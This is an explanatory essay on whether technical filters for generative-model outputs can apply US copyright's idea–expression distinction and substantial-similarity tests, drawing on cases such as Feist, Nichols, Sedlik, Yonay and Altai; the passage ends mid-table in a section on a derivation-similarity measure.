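# Can technical systems apply copyright's line between idea and protected expression?

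## The legal rule a system would have to apply

Copyright gives the author of a book, film, picture or song the right to stop other people from copying it. The right covers the author's particular way of expressing something, but not the ideas, facts and methods in the work, which anyone may use. Lawyers call this the idea–expression distinction. For example, a novelist who writes about two feuding families can stop a rival from reprinting her chapters, but not from writing about feuding families.

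Generative models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, have given copyright's distinction between idea and expression a new practical use. Developers train these models on enormous collections of existing works, and an output sometimes closely resembles one of them. Developers would like software that blocks copied expression, but not ideas, before the output reaches a user. Whether any software can do that depends first on what the legal rule is.

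### The statute and the reason for it

In the United States, the rule is section 102 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (a) grants copyright in "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible medium, such as paper or film. Subsection (b) excludes "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes or illustrates it.

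Facts are not on that list by name, but courts treat them as discoveries. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991) that the first person to report a fact has discovered it rather than created it.

Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, calls the idea–expression distinction the most fundamental limit on copyright's scope and notes that the Supreme Court has relied on it to explain why copyright does not violate the constitutional right to free speech. A filter that blocks ideas along with expression therefore withholds material that the law deliberately leaves to the public.

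### What a plaintiff has to prove

*Feist* shows the parts of an infringement claim unusually clearly. Rural Telephone Service published a telephone directory for part of Kansas. Feist Publications used Rural's listings without permission for a larger directory covering eleven service areas. Of the 46,878 listings Feist printed, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The copying was beyond doubt, but Rural still lost because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and listing them alphabetically is not creative.

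A plaintiff must prove ownership of a valid copyright and, in the U.S. Supreme Court's words in Feist v. Rural, "copying of constituent elements of the work that are original". Validity requires only that the author made the work independently and with some minimal creativity. The second element contains two separate questions. One is whether the defendant copied from the work at all, which lawyers call copying in fact. The other is whether the defendant took enough protected expression, which they call substantial similarity. Protected expression is what remains of the work once ideas, facts, stock elements and borrowed material are set aside. Rural, the plaintiff in Feist, proved copying in fact but lost on substantial similarity.

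Direct evidence of copying is often missing, so plaintiffs usually prove copying by showing access and similarity. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, publishes model jury instructions. Its *17.18 Copyright Infringement* defines access as a "reasonable opportunity" to see, hear or copy the earlier work. Wide distribution of that work can establish access, but its presence on a website alone does not. *17.17 Copying* allows a plaintiff with no evidence of access to prove copying by showing a "striking similarity", one that coincidence would not explain.

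When a plaintiff sues a model's developer, access will often be the easiest point to prove, since the training data may well include the work. The Ninth Circuit used to accept a weaker showing of similarity when the evidence of access was strong, but it abolished that rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020).

There is no infringement without copying, however alike the works are. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who, unaware of each other, write identical poems. Both poems are original, and both poets get a copyright. Judge Learned Hand had made the same point in the Second Circuit's *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation* (1936). If someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" somehow composed it again, Hand wrote, that person would be an author. Independent creation can succeed as a defence even where the defendant had access to the earlier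 work. In a case about jeweled pins that the Ninth Circuit cites in its instruction, the defendants had access to the plaintiff's pin and made one that looked obviously similar, but the trial court found that they had created it independently.

This is a problem for software that measures how alike two works are, because likeness is only evidence of copying. A developer whose training data contained the earlier work would probably struggle to prove independent creation, but one who can show that the data did not contain it has a defense that a similarity score cannot detect. Lemley, who discloses that he represents the image-model company Stability AI in copyright lawsuits, expects similarity to be even weaker evidence when the earlier work is itself AI-generated. The human creativity then lies mostly in the prompt, and a resemblance between two outputs is weak evidence that anyone copied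 a prompt.

### Taking out what nobody owns

Before comparing two works, a court removes the unprotected elements, a step called filtration. The Ninth Circuit did this in *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp.* (2026). The heirs of Ehud Yonay, who wrote a 1983 magazine article about the US Navy's "Top Gun" fighter school, sued over the film *Top Gun: Maverick*. The court found that the two works were similar only in unprotected elements. The heirs pointed out that both works mention how the F-14's wings move, but that is a fact about a real aircraft. Yonay's description of the wings opening "like an eagle's" is expression, and it does not appear in the film. The only dialogue the works share is "fight's on", which real pilots say before an exercise. The other similarities the heirs cited, such as confident and competitive pilots, were too general to protect.

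The heirs had also offered a literary expert's opinion, which the trial judge excluded because the expert had not filtered out the facts. The appeals court upheld that decision. A similarity score computed on two whole texts also fails to filter out the facts.

Merger is one of two further doctrines that decide what filtration removes. It applies when an idea can be expressed in only one way, or very few. Protecting the expression would give its author control of the idea, so copyright protects neither. *The Distinction Between Idea and Expression* traces merger to *Baker v. Selden*, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court case about bookkeeping forms. Under *Baker*, copying someone's expression of an unprotected system does not infringe if using the system requires that copying.

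Scènes à faire are the stock elements expected in a genre or subject, such as instructors and trainees in a story set at a flying school. In a dispute over the Bratz dolls, the judge wrote that "Degas can't prohibit other artists from painting ballerinas" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026), courts filter out stock elements as of the date of the alleged infringement. An element that was once expressive can therefore lose protection after enough authors adopt it, so a fixed list of clichés would slowly go out of date.

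Filtering piece by piece can also remove too much. The Ninth Circuit repeated in *Yonay* that an original selection and arrangement of unprotected elements can itself be protected. A program that discards every stock element may therefore lose a protected arrangement of them.

The expression that remains after filtration determines how broadly a work is protected. Thick protection covers looser imitation as well as close copying, while thin protection covers only near-identical copying. WIPO's *Barbie and Bratz*, an explainer from the UN's intellectual property agency, contrasts a mystery novel, whose idea an author can express in many ways, with a computer icon for discarding files, which offers few options. A work infringes the novel's copyright if it is "substantially similar", but infringes the icon's only if it is "virtually identical". The Ninth Circuit's *Mattel v. MGA Entertainment*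 (2010), the Bratz case, treats the two standards as effectively the same when a work has few protectable features. That case involved both thick and thin protection. According to the law firm Finnegan's *July/August 2010 Issue* (2010), the court gave the preliminary doll only thin protection, but saw a wide range of available expression in the sketches.

Haviv and colleagues place factual news reports and standard product photographs at the thin end of copyright protection, and novels with developed characters at the thick end, where even heavy rewording can infringe. A single similarity threshold for all works would therefore be too strict for news reports or too lax for novels, and quite possibly both.

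### Hand's levels of generality

The best-known account of where ideas stop and expression begins is Hand's opinion for the Second Circuit in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Nichols, who wrote the hit play *Abie's Irish Rose*, claimed that Universal's film *The Cohens and the Kellys* had copied it. Litman (2015) argues in *Silent Similarity* that modern readers miss the case's central problem, which was how a work made entirely of pictures could infringe one made entirely of words. Because the two works had no text in common, the court had to compare their characters and incidents.

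Hand observed that anyone can restate a play in increasingly general terms by leaving out more of what happens, until all that remains is a bare statement of what the play is about, or perhaps just its title. Protection stops somewhere in this "series of abstractions", because otherwise the playwright would own the ideas. Hand wrote of the stopping point, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

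Treat *Abie's Irish Rose* as a play in copyright today, and suppose that a model's output takes one of the following from it.

| Level | What the output takes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact dialogue | The characters' lines, word for word | Protected, apart from stock phrases |
| 2. Detailed incident | A son secretly marries an Irish Catholic girl and presents her to his father as Jewish. Her father arrives with a priest, too late to stop the wedding. A year later both grandfathers turn up at Christmas, one with gifts for a boy and one with gifts for a girl, and learn that there are twins | Probably protected, even in entirely new words |
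| 3. Outline | A Jewish and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, grandchildren arrive, the fathers make peace | Free, as the court held |
| 4. Theme | Feuding families whose children fall in love | Free |

Protection plausibly ends between the second level and the third. Hand found only the level 3 outline in both works, and he compared it to the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*. He also had no doubt that two plays could correspond closely enough in plot to infringe, so a work that copied level 2 in new words would probably still infringe. The hard cases fall between these two levels. If the film had kept the play's two religious zealots and had let a grandchild reconcile them, the case would have been much closer, because Hand relied on the film's differences on those points in ruling for Universal.

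Hand's opinion gives reason not to read his remark about the boundary as despair. He conceded that any line would look arbitrary, but wrote "that is no excuse for not drawing it". Marquette University Law School's *Learned Hand* (2018) also warns against misreading him in its subtitle, *You're Reading Him Wrong*. Balganesh (2024), in *Learned Hand's Copyright Law*, calls Hand's judicial method "empowered incertitude". A judge can decide that one case falls clearly on one side without having a formula for the rest.

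Hand also rejected a formula of sorts. The playwright had submitted a "quadrangle" that represented each of the four shared characters by the emotions he or she displays, and offered the parallels as proof. Hand found the adjectives "so general as to be quite useless". Both fathers feel "love", for example, but one dotes on his son and the other is merely overcome, once, by his daughter's distress. Hand preferred the impressions of a spectator. His objection also applies to any current method that reduces stories to lists of traits and compares the lists.

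### Fair use is a separate question

A use that is substantially similar to a protected work may still be lawful as fair use. Fair use covers certain criticism, research and parody, among other uses, and courts decide it case by case on grounds other than likeness. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided a dispute over a tattoo of Miles Davis that the tattoo artist Kat Von D had based on Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph. The jury found that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph, so the tattoo needed no defence. Her pictures of the work in progress showed the photograph itself, and Naraghi reports in *When Substantial Similarity Becomes Subjective* that the jury found those similar enough. Sujek records in *Facts Not Feelings* that her social media posts showing the photograph and tattoo were nonetheless fair use. A similarity checker would have correctly flagged the posts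 as similar, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that they were unlawful.

### Where a technical system can act

In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) describe generative AI as a supply chain that runs from creative works through datasets, training and fine-tuning to a deployed service and its outputs. Developers can reduce copying early in the chain, for instance by leaving works out of the training data. A system can judge a particular output only once someone asks for it, and from then on it can act at three points.

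The first is the prompt. Software can refuse or rewrite a request that names a protected work. But it can check only the request, and a request at level 4, such as "write a comedy about feuding families", can still produce an output at level 2.

The next stage is sampling, when the model produces the output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. Software can alter the probabilities or redirect the steps as they happen. This works better against copied wording, which shows up within a few tokens, than against a copied plot, which may take pages to appear.

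Finally, a system can compare the whole finished text or image with a reference set of protected works, then release, rewrite or block it. The system can find only copying from works in that set.

### Which steps a program could take

The test for each legal step is whether a program, given the earlier work and the output, would reach the same answer as a court. For a few steps, the program can compute what the court needs. It can find every run of words that the output shares with a known text, and a developer with good records can look up whether the work was in the training data.

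Most of the rule calls for estimates: which elements are facts or stock, how thick the protection is, and at what level of generality two stories match. Existing theory about what models retain does not provide these estimates. Haviv and colleagues point out that some of its results prove a trained model holds information about its training data without showing what that information is, and the mathematics does not distinguish expression from other information. Researchers can, however, test estimates against decided cases. For example, a program comparing the *Yonay* article with the film should treat the moving wings as unprotected and the eagle as protected. Such tests are imperfect because, as Hand warned in *Nichols*, earlier decisions "cannot help much in a new case" once the dispute goes beyond literal copying.

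Judges and juries handle other steps. In the Ninth Circuit, the judge tells the jury which elements are unprotectable and whether the standard is substantial similarity or virtual identity, according to the circuit's comment on its similarity instruction. The jury then decides how the works would strike an ordinary reasonable observer. Copying and improper appropriation are also questions of fact for the jury, under the Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement*. A program can try to forecast the verdict, and researchers can measure how often it succeeds, but the test behind that verdict is disputed. Two of the circuit's judges called it "flawed" and "standardless" in the tattoo case, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* (2026). The heirs contend in their *Yonay Petition* (2026) to the Supreme Court that the federal appeals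 courts are deeply divided over which test to use.

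## Choosing which similarity test to encode

American federal appeals courts agree that infringement requires substantial similarity, but they test for it differently. *Brief of Amici Curiae Profs. Daryl Lim and Eugene Volokh*, filed in the Supreme Court in August 2026, sorts the courts into two groups. The Second, Third, Fifth, Seventh and D.C. Circuits rely on the reaction of an ordinary observer. The Fourth, Eighth and Ninth use two tests, one for objective likeness and one for overall impression. A copyright owner could sue a nationwide AI service in either group of circuits, so a developer who encodes one approach still has to consider how courts using the other would treat the same output.

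### The ordinary observer

The ordinary observer test dates from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), in which the composer Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of copying his songs. Judge Jerome Frank separated copying in fact from improper appropriation and gave each question its own rules of evidence.

The jury decides whether there was copying in fact, and experts may testify on that question and analyze the works element by element. A musicologist could point to an unusual interval in both songs that coincidence is unlikely to explain, even if no listener would notice it.

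Expert testimony is irrelevant to improper appropriation, where the jurors decide whether Porter took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he wrongfully took something belonging to Arnstein. Frank ruled out comparing the songs on paper or relying on trained musicians' judgment, because lay listeners were the audience for popular music. Lim and Volokh add that this test focuses on the works' similarities, not their differences. The reason, which Hand had given ten years earlier in *Sheldon*, is that the parts a copier wrote independently do not excuse the parts he took.

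A similarity score can easily understate copying when the later work is much longer than the earlier one. If a 300-page novel reproduces someone else's ten-page story in full, dividing the shared text by the combined length of both works gives a very low score. It makes more sense to measure how much of the earlier work's protected expression appears in the output.

The Seventh Circuit calls likeness that helps prove copying in fact "probative similarity" to avoid confusion with substantial similarity. The fictitious listings in *Feist* are an example.

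A program that imitates the jury's decision on improper appropriation needs the two works and some evidence of how their intended audience responds to them. It should not take an expert's list of shared elements as input, because jurors are not supposed to rely on one at this stage.

### Works built from borrowed parts

Ordinary observers notice similarities whatever their source. Lim and Volokh point out that two pictures of dolphins crossing underwater will look somewhat alike because dolphins look alike. Courts that use the ordinary observer test therefore apply a stricter version, the more discerning observer test, when a work includes material from the public domain. The plaintiff must then show substantial similarity based only on the elements that make the work copyrightable.

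The Second Circuit added a limit in *Boisson v. Banian* (2001), a case about alphabet quilts. A court must not break a quilt into pieces and compare only the protected ones, because each piece is just a letter, color or symbol that nobody owns. The quilter's contribution may be how she arranged them, so jurors must discount the borrowed parts while still looking at the whole.

A person can probably discount borrowed elements while still considering how the author arranged them, at least roughly. A program needs two conflicting inputs to do this, a list of the borrowed elements to discount and a record of how the author arranged them. *Boisson* rejects the simpler method of deleting the listed elements first and comparing what is left.

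The jury still decides, without help from experts. In software cases, however, the Second Circuit lets experts help with its method, called abstraction-filtration-comparison.

### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

The Ninth Circuit created its pair of tests in *Sid & Marty Krofft Television Productions v. McDonald's* (1977). The plaintiffs owned the copyright in the children's television series *H.R. Pufnstuf* and claimed that McDonald's had copied it in commercials featuring a character called Mayor McCheese.

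The extrinsic test began as a comparison of ideas, using "specific criteria which can be listed and analyzed", such as the type of artwork and the subject matter. Experts could testify, and a judge could often decide the question without a jury. The intrinsic test compared expression and depended on the response of an ordinary reasonable person, without expert testimony or analysis of the works' separate elements. The jury had found for the plaintiffs, and the appeals court affirmed. The characters differed in their clothing, colors and mannerisms, but the court held that the commercials had captured the show's "total concept and feel".

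A test for similarity of ideas was odd in copyright law, and it did not last. Judge Johnstone traces the change in his concurrence in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). Later courts kept adding to what the extrinsic test compared, until it covered nearly everything concrete in a work. In *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), the Ninth Circuit accepted this and redefined the extrinsic test as an objective comparison of expression. That left little for the intrinsic test to do, and the court described the intrinsic test as "virtually devoid of analysis".

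Under the current extrinsic test, a court filters out the unprotected elements and compares the rest. For a film or novel, the comparison covers plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events. The jury applies the intrinsic test, and a plaintiff has to pass both tests.

| Question | Who decides | Experts | What a program would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in fact | Jury | Yes | Both works and the training records |
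| Ordinary observer | Jury, unless reasonable jurors could not differ | No | Both works and data on how the intended audience reacts |
| More discerning observer | As for the ordinary observer | No, except for software | The same, with the borrowed elements marked and their arrangement recorded |
| Extrinsic | Judge, where the answer is clear enough, otherwise jury | Yes | The protected elements of the earlier work and any counterparts in the output |
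| Intrinsic | Almost always the jury | No | Both works and data on ordinary people's overall impressions |

Commentators disagree about how much the two camps differ in practice. William Patry, who wrote a leading copyright treatise, says that "the two tests bear no resemblance to each other". Lim and Volokh agree that the choice of test could change the outcome of a case, though they concede that it is hard to know whether it did in any particular one. The wording overlaps somewhat, because the Second Circuit also looks at "total concept and feel". But a Ninth Circuit plaintiff has to win both an itemized comparison and a general one, while *Arnstein* requires no separate itemized comparison. That difference matters to a developer because software handles itemized comparisons better than general impressions.

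### The traced tattoo

The dispute over Kat Von D's tattoo of Miles Davis shows how widely the results of the Ninth Circuit's two tests can differ. In 1989, Jeffrey Sedlik took the photograph at issue, which shows Davis against a black background with a finger to his lips. According to the Ninth Circuit, Sedlik adjusted Davis's fingers to represent a series of musical notes, arranged his hair, chose the clothes and jewelry, directed his expression and set the lighting.

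In 2017 a trumpet-playing friend of Von D's chose the photograph as the reference for a tattoo, which she gave him for free. She traced a copy of the photograph, made a stencil from the tracing and transferred it to his arm. She then shaded the tattoo freehand, with the photograph beside her. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

Her defense pointed out that she had added shading and texture to the face, altered the waves in the hair to give a sense of movement, and left out the black background, Davis's clothing and Sedlik's reflection in Davis's eyes. The jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm, and in January 2024 they found that it was not substantially similar to the photograph. They found the same for her sketch and four social media posts.

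A three-judge panel affirmed on 2 January 2026. The Ninth Circuit does not second-guess a jury's finding under the intrinsic test, and a plaintiff who fails that test loses, so the panel did not have to decide whether the photograph's protected elements appeared in the tattoo. It also could not review the trial judge's earlier refusal to decide the case for Sedlik without a jury, because the refusal rested on disputed facts and a full trial had followed.

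Two of the three judges, Wardlaw and Johnstone, accepted this only because precedent required it. Each wrote a concurrence and joined the other's, and both would have held that the tattoo infringed.

Wardlaw mainly objects that jurors are told to compare the works' total "concept" although section 102(b) excludes concepts from protection. Comparing their "feel" is little better, since a work's feel may come from elements that nobody owns. She also doubts that untrained observers can compare works in different media, and suspects that they may almost never find that a photograph and a tattoo feel the same. She quotes an Eleventh Circuit example of the opposite mistake, in which jurors who see that 90 percent of a work is a copy will find it hard to rule out infringement, even when the defendant did not take the protectable part. A program that reports a 90 percent match could lead its users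 to make the same mistake.

Johnstone argues that the phrase "total concept and feel" has lost its original meaning. The Ninth Circuit first used it in 1970, in *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card*, to describe the cards' combination of words, lettering and artwork. Anyone could use the stock phrases on the cards, but the combination was original, and the defendant had copied it. Jurors now hear the phrase with almost no explanation and consult their own reactions, although Johnstone says their job is to find "facts, not feelings".

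On 9 June 2026 the court agreed to rehear the case en banc, meaning before a larger panel of its judges, and vacated the January opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026). The larger panel heard argument on 29 September and had not issued a public decision by early December. Until it does, the court's older precedents still require both tests.

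### What might replace the intrinsic test

Sedlik wants the court to drop the intrinsic test and keep a single objective one. His lawyers call their proposal an element-based framework in Glaser Weil's *Ninth Circuit Accepts En Banc Review in Sedlik Copyright Case*. Earlier in the appeal, he argued that a judge, rather than a "poorly-instructed jury swayed by a celebrity defendant", should have decided infringement (Bloomberg Government, *Miles Davis Tattoo Case Turns on Jury Copyright Roles*, 2025).

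A less drastic version keeps the jury but narrows its task. Law, disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?* describes a proposal in which the judge first rules on which elements of the work are protectable, and the jury then decides only whether the defendant copied them to a material extent. This would be very useful to developers of similarity programs. Even in cases that went to trial, judges would produce written rulings on individual elements, which a bare verdict does not provide, and developers could check a program's filtration against each ruling.

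The best-developed defense of the current test comes from the big film studios, which both bring and defend copyright suits. The Motion Picture Association's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) takes no position on whether the tattoo verdict was right. It argues that one unusual case is a poor reason to rewrite a test that also covers films, music and novels, especially since the jurors have seen the tattoo and the judges have not. Studios and courts have worked with the intrinsic test for nearly fifty years, and Congress could have changed it at any time.

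The studios' stronger argument is that audiences experience a work as a whole, so a court that compares only elements may miss a taking that any viewer would recognize. They cite *Krofft*, where a strict comparison of parts would have found many differences, and *Pasillas v. McDonald's* (1991), where two Halloween masks showed the same idea, the man in the moon, with quite different personalities. But *Pasillas* does little to support the use of juries, because judges decided it without one.

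The Motion Picture Association would meet the objection about concepts by having jurors compare the works' overall "artistic effect" or "artistic impression". That would remove the conflict with section 102(b), but it would not answer Johnstone's objection, because jurors would have no more guidance than before and a plaintiff who lost would still have no real appeal.

The concern about wholes also seems weaker than the studios suggest. Johnstone points out that the extrinsic test now covers the original selection and arrangement of elements, which was the issue in the greeting-card case. An objective test that gives real weight to arrangement could catch much of the similarity the studios want a jury to assess, though judges may not apply the test that way.

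### Filtration without a jury

On the day the tattoo panel ruled, another Ninth Circuit panel decided *Yonay v. Paramount*, the dispute over *Top Gun: Maverick*. That case never reached a jury because the trial judge ruled for Paramount in 2024 under the extrinsic test alone. The appeals court agreed that "what is protected is not similar, and what is similar is not protected". To survive that stage, a plaintiff must identify protectable expression, or an original arrangement, that appears in the accused work, according to IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz*.

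The magazine writer's heirs asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (No. 26-61). They complained that the lower courts had never considered whether an ordinary observer could find the creative elements of the works similar as a whole, and that the Ninth Circuit's test "invites courts to lose the forest for the trees". Paramount replied that the differences between the circuits' tests were "semantic". The justices declined to hear the appeal on 7 December 2026 (CP24, *U.S. Supreme Court turns away 'Top Gun: Maverick' copyright dispute*, 2026). Their refusal leaves the circuits divided and does not endorse the Ninth Circuit's approach. Lim and Volokh note that the Fourth and Eighth Circuits will still have the intrinsic test even if the tattoo case ends it in the Ninth.

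Sedlik lost before a jury and wants an objective comparison, while the Yonay heirs lost on an objective comparison and wanted an observer's view of the whole. Each asked for the test that gave them some hope of winning, so it is hard to tell from their requests which test favors copyright owners overall. Lim and Volokh think each test may favor some plaintiffs and some defendants.

### What counts as the right answer

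To check a similarity program, a developer needs examples with known answers, which machine-learning researchers call ground truth. If the test set includes the Davis photograph and the tattoo, it is unclear whether a program that flags the tattoo has made an error. The jury found the two works not similar, but two appellate judges thought the tattoo infringed, and the tattoo shop had called it identical.

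The jury gave no reason for its verdict. In rejecting Sedlik's arguments on the extrinsic test, the trial judge inferred that the jury must have thought Von D copied only unprotected elements. The Ninth Circuit panel upheld the verdict on the ground that the works did not feel alike. A program would learn quite different things about photographs from these two explanations.

Published decisions are also a skewed sample. Johnstone describes an asymmetry in the Ninth Circuit that favors defendants both before and after trial. Defendants can win before trial by showing that the works fail the extrinsic test, but plaintiffs almost never win that early, because the intrinsic test needs a jury. He found only one published exception, a 2017 case in which the two works were "overwhelmingly identical". After trial, a defendant can appeal a finding of infringement under the extrinsic test, and the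 court has reversed several. It has never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under the intrinsic test. Mistaken findings of no infringement therefore stay in the record, and a model trained on these outcomes would probably predict infringement too rarely.

Jurors also have information that a program comparing two files does not. By the time they compare the works, they have usually heard how the defendant made the second one. In experiments reported in *Judging Similarity* (2014), Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan asked lay people to judge how similar works were, and varied the background information. People tended to see more similarity when they knew that copying had taken place, or that the original had taken a lot of work to create, even though neither fact changes the works themselves.

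If that holds in the courtroom, jurors who have sat through a trial are answering a somewhat different question from annotators who see only the two works, because the jurors' judgments of similarity also reflect what they know about the defendant's conduct. In a lawsuit over an AI output, the jury may well hear that the developer trained the model on the plaintiff's work, so a program tuned to annotators' judgments would tend to underestimate the legal risk.

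Training a filter on verdicts would fix that only by reproducing jurors' bias, because whether the defendant copied is supposed to be a separate question from how much protected expression the defendant took. Judgments from people who see only the works seem the better target, with a stricter threshold to allow for what jurors will learn about the copying. The experiments show only a tendency, and the tattoo jury found no similarity even though it knew about the tracing paper.

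### The European test

European Union law has no equivalent of the American jury's judgment of overall impression. In *Mio and konektra* (December 2025), two joined disputes over dining tables and a modular shelving system, the EU's Court of Justice held that to find infringement, a national court must determine whether the defendant's product recognizably reproduces creative elements of the protected work. It does not matter whether the two products make the same overall visual impression.

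The ruling's test is much closer to the extrinsic test than to the intrinsic one. Someone still has to identify the creative elements and decide whether they are recognizable in the second object, so the ruling does not reduce infringement to a calculation. But a program that matches elements would be making the right kind of comparison.

In this ruling, the Court of Justice held that the degree of a work's originality is irrelevant to whether someone has infringed it, whereas American courts give only thin protection to works with few creative choices. If a developer loosens the similarity threshold for such works in the United States, the same setting may not be safe in Europe.

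### Which test to build

The extrinsic test is the best one to build first. A person can list and check the elements it compares, experts may help to list them, and judges explain their conclusions in written opinions. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff must also pass both tests, so an output that is not extrinsically similar to a work cannot infringe it. A program that estimated extrinsic similarity accurately could release such outputs without predicting a jury's impressions.

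An extrinsic filter could not establish that the outputs that fail it are unlawful. The tattoo would very likely have failed such a filter, but the jury cleared it. A filter that blocks everything extrinsically similar will therefore block some outputs that juries would allow. Users lose those outputs, but overblocking is the safer mistake for a developer who wants to avoid lawsuits.

The larger gap is in the Second Circuit and the courts that follow it. Jurors there might see copying in the work as a whole that an itemized comparison missed, particularly if the program handled arrangement badly. Adding a check of overall impression would help, as long as the developer uses it only to flag more outputs for review and never to override the extrinsic check.

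This design should still work under most of the rulings the Ninth Circuit might make in the tattoo case. If the court drops the intrinsic test, the extrinsic comparison becomes the whole test. If it adopts the studios' rewording, both tests remain and only the jury instruction changes. A switch to the ordinary observer test, which Lim and Volokh consider possible but "far from certain", would be harder to accommodate because the design would then have to rely mostly on its check of overall impression.

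## Separating ideas from expression inside a work

A filter built on the extrinsic test compares an output with the protected parts of an earlier work, so someone has to identify those parts first. For software, courts have a step-by-step procedure for this, which comes from the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992). Researchers have tried to turn some of the procedure's steps into measurements.

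### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the scheduler's requests into the form that each of three IBM operating systems required. Claude Arney, a programmer, left the company for a competitor, Altai, took ADAPTER's source code with him and used it to write a similar component called OSCAR. About 30 percent of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER. Altai accepted liability for that version and paid $364,444 in damages.

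Altai's president apparently learned of the copying only from the lawsuit. He locked Arney's copy away and assigned eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR to rewrite it, which took about six months. The new version shared almost no lines with ADAPTER, but Computer Associates argued that its structure was still too similar.

In an earlier case, *Whelan*, the Third Circuit had treated a program's overall purpose as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. It identified the program's idea as the efficient management of a dental laboratory, which left most of the program's structure protected. The Second Circuit rejected this approach because a program can contain many ideas at different levels, and it set out three steps instead.

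In the first step, abstraction, the court applies Hand's series of abstractions from *Nichols* to software by describing the earlier program at several levels, from the code up to its general function.

In the next step, filtration, the court removes elements dictated by efficiency at each level, because an efficient solution with few alternatives has merged with its idea. It also removes elements dictated by outside factors, such as the hardware, compatibility with other programs or standard industry practice, which are software's version of scènes à faire. Finally, it removes material taken from the public domain.

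In the comparison step, the court asks whether the defendant copied any of what remains and how important the copied part was to the plaintiff's program. When the court applied the procedure to the rewritten OSCAR, almost nothing was left to compare, and Altai won.

| Level | What the trial judge found |
|---|---|
| Code | Virtually no identical lines |
| Parameter lists (information passed between parts of the program) and macros (single instructions that start a series of operations) | A few resembled protected elements but contributed little to the program. The rest were functional or in the public domain |
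| Services requested from the operating system | Overlap dictated by the programs that the component had to work with |
| General outline | Too simple and obvious to count |

The trial judge had filtered Altai's program, but the appeals court said that judges should filter the plaintiff's. The defendant's own additions are irrelevant, and a court that starts with them may overlook a small but vital piece of copying. Starting with the plaintiff's work also suits a generation-time system, because a developer can filter each work in the reference set before the model produces any output, and then update the results as elements become stock.

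### Why the procedure suits software better than fiction or pictures

Programmers usually work from a general purpose down to modules and then to code, so a court can find the levels of abstraction by retracing their steps. The court can also use function as a test for filtration, because an expert can say whether a module is necessary to perform a task efficiently or whether the operating system requires a particular request.

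Fiction has no equivalent test, because efficiency dictates very little in a novel. The Second Circuit contrasted an account of Humpty Dumpty's fall with a recipe for scrambled eggs, which serves a practical purpose. A ghost story, for example, doesn't require its ghost to be a drowned schoolteacher. A court therefore has to rely mostly on judgments about which elements are stock.

Pictures are harder still, because they have no obvious levels of abstraction. In Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis, the pose, lighting and facial expression appear together, and a viewer could describe the finger at the lips as a gesture for silence, a pose or an exact arrangement of one hand. Each description puts the line between idea and protected expression in a different place.

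The court also made an exception for software to its usual rule on experts. It allowed the trial judge to rely on Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, because lay people may find programs impenetrable. It said it was not changing the role of lay observers in cases about music, visual works or literature.

*Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) reports that the Tenth Circuit uses the abstraction-filtration-comparison test in all copyright cases and that the Sixth Circuit uses a slight variation. It also reports that other courts have adapted filtration to dolls, advertisements and architecture. CopyJudge, an automated system for judging images, follows the same three steps.

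Even for software, the procedure is not a ready-made specification. Digital Law Online, a legal reference text, notes that the procedure's wording is unfamiliar to the computer scientists who have to help courts apply it. Five computer scientists, including the expert from *Altai*, discussed its complexity in a brief to a court.

### Measuring what the earlier work contributes

Scheffler and colleagues leave filtration to the court and try to quantify the comparison between the earlier and later works. They consider two hypothetical computer programs that each print out the later work. Only one of them can read the earlier work. If that access allows it to be much shorter than the other program, the later work probably took a lot from the earlier one.

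Call the earlier work *x*, the later work *y* and the background *b*. The background is everything that both programs may use for free, including the unprotected parts of both works and other relevant material, such as books in the public domain. A program's cost is its length in bits plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run. LK(*y* | *b*) is the cost of the cheapest program that produces *y* from the background alone. The measure, called derivation similarity, is the saving that comes from adding *x*:

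derivation similarity = LK(*y* | *b*) − LK(*y* | *b*, *x*)

The score is zero if *x* doesn't help produce *y*. If *y* is an exact copy of *x*, the score is about the full bit count for producing *y* without *x*. Running time usually matters little, since a billion steps add only about 30 bits. Counting it removes the advantage of a very short program that tries every possible text until it finds the right one.

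Suppose that a later ghost story follows an earlier one incident by incident, but in new words. The bit counts below are invented.

| Court's ruling on the incidents | Cost without the earlier story | Cost with it | Derivation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 50,000 bits | 41,000 bits | 9,000 bits |
| Stock | 41,200 bits | 41,000 bits | 200 bits |

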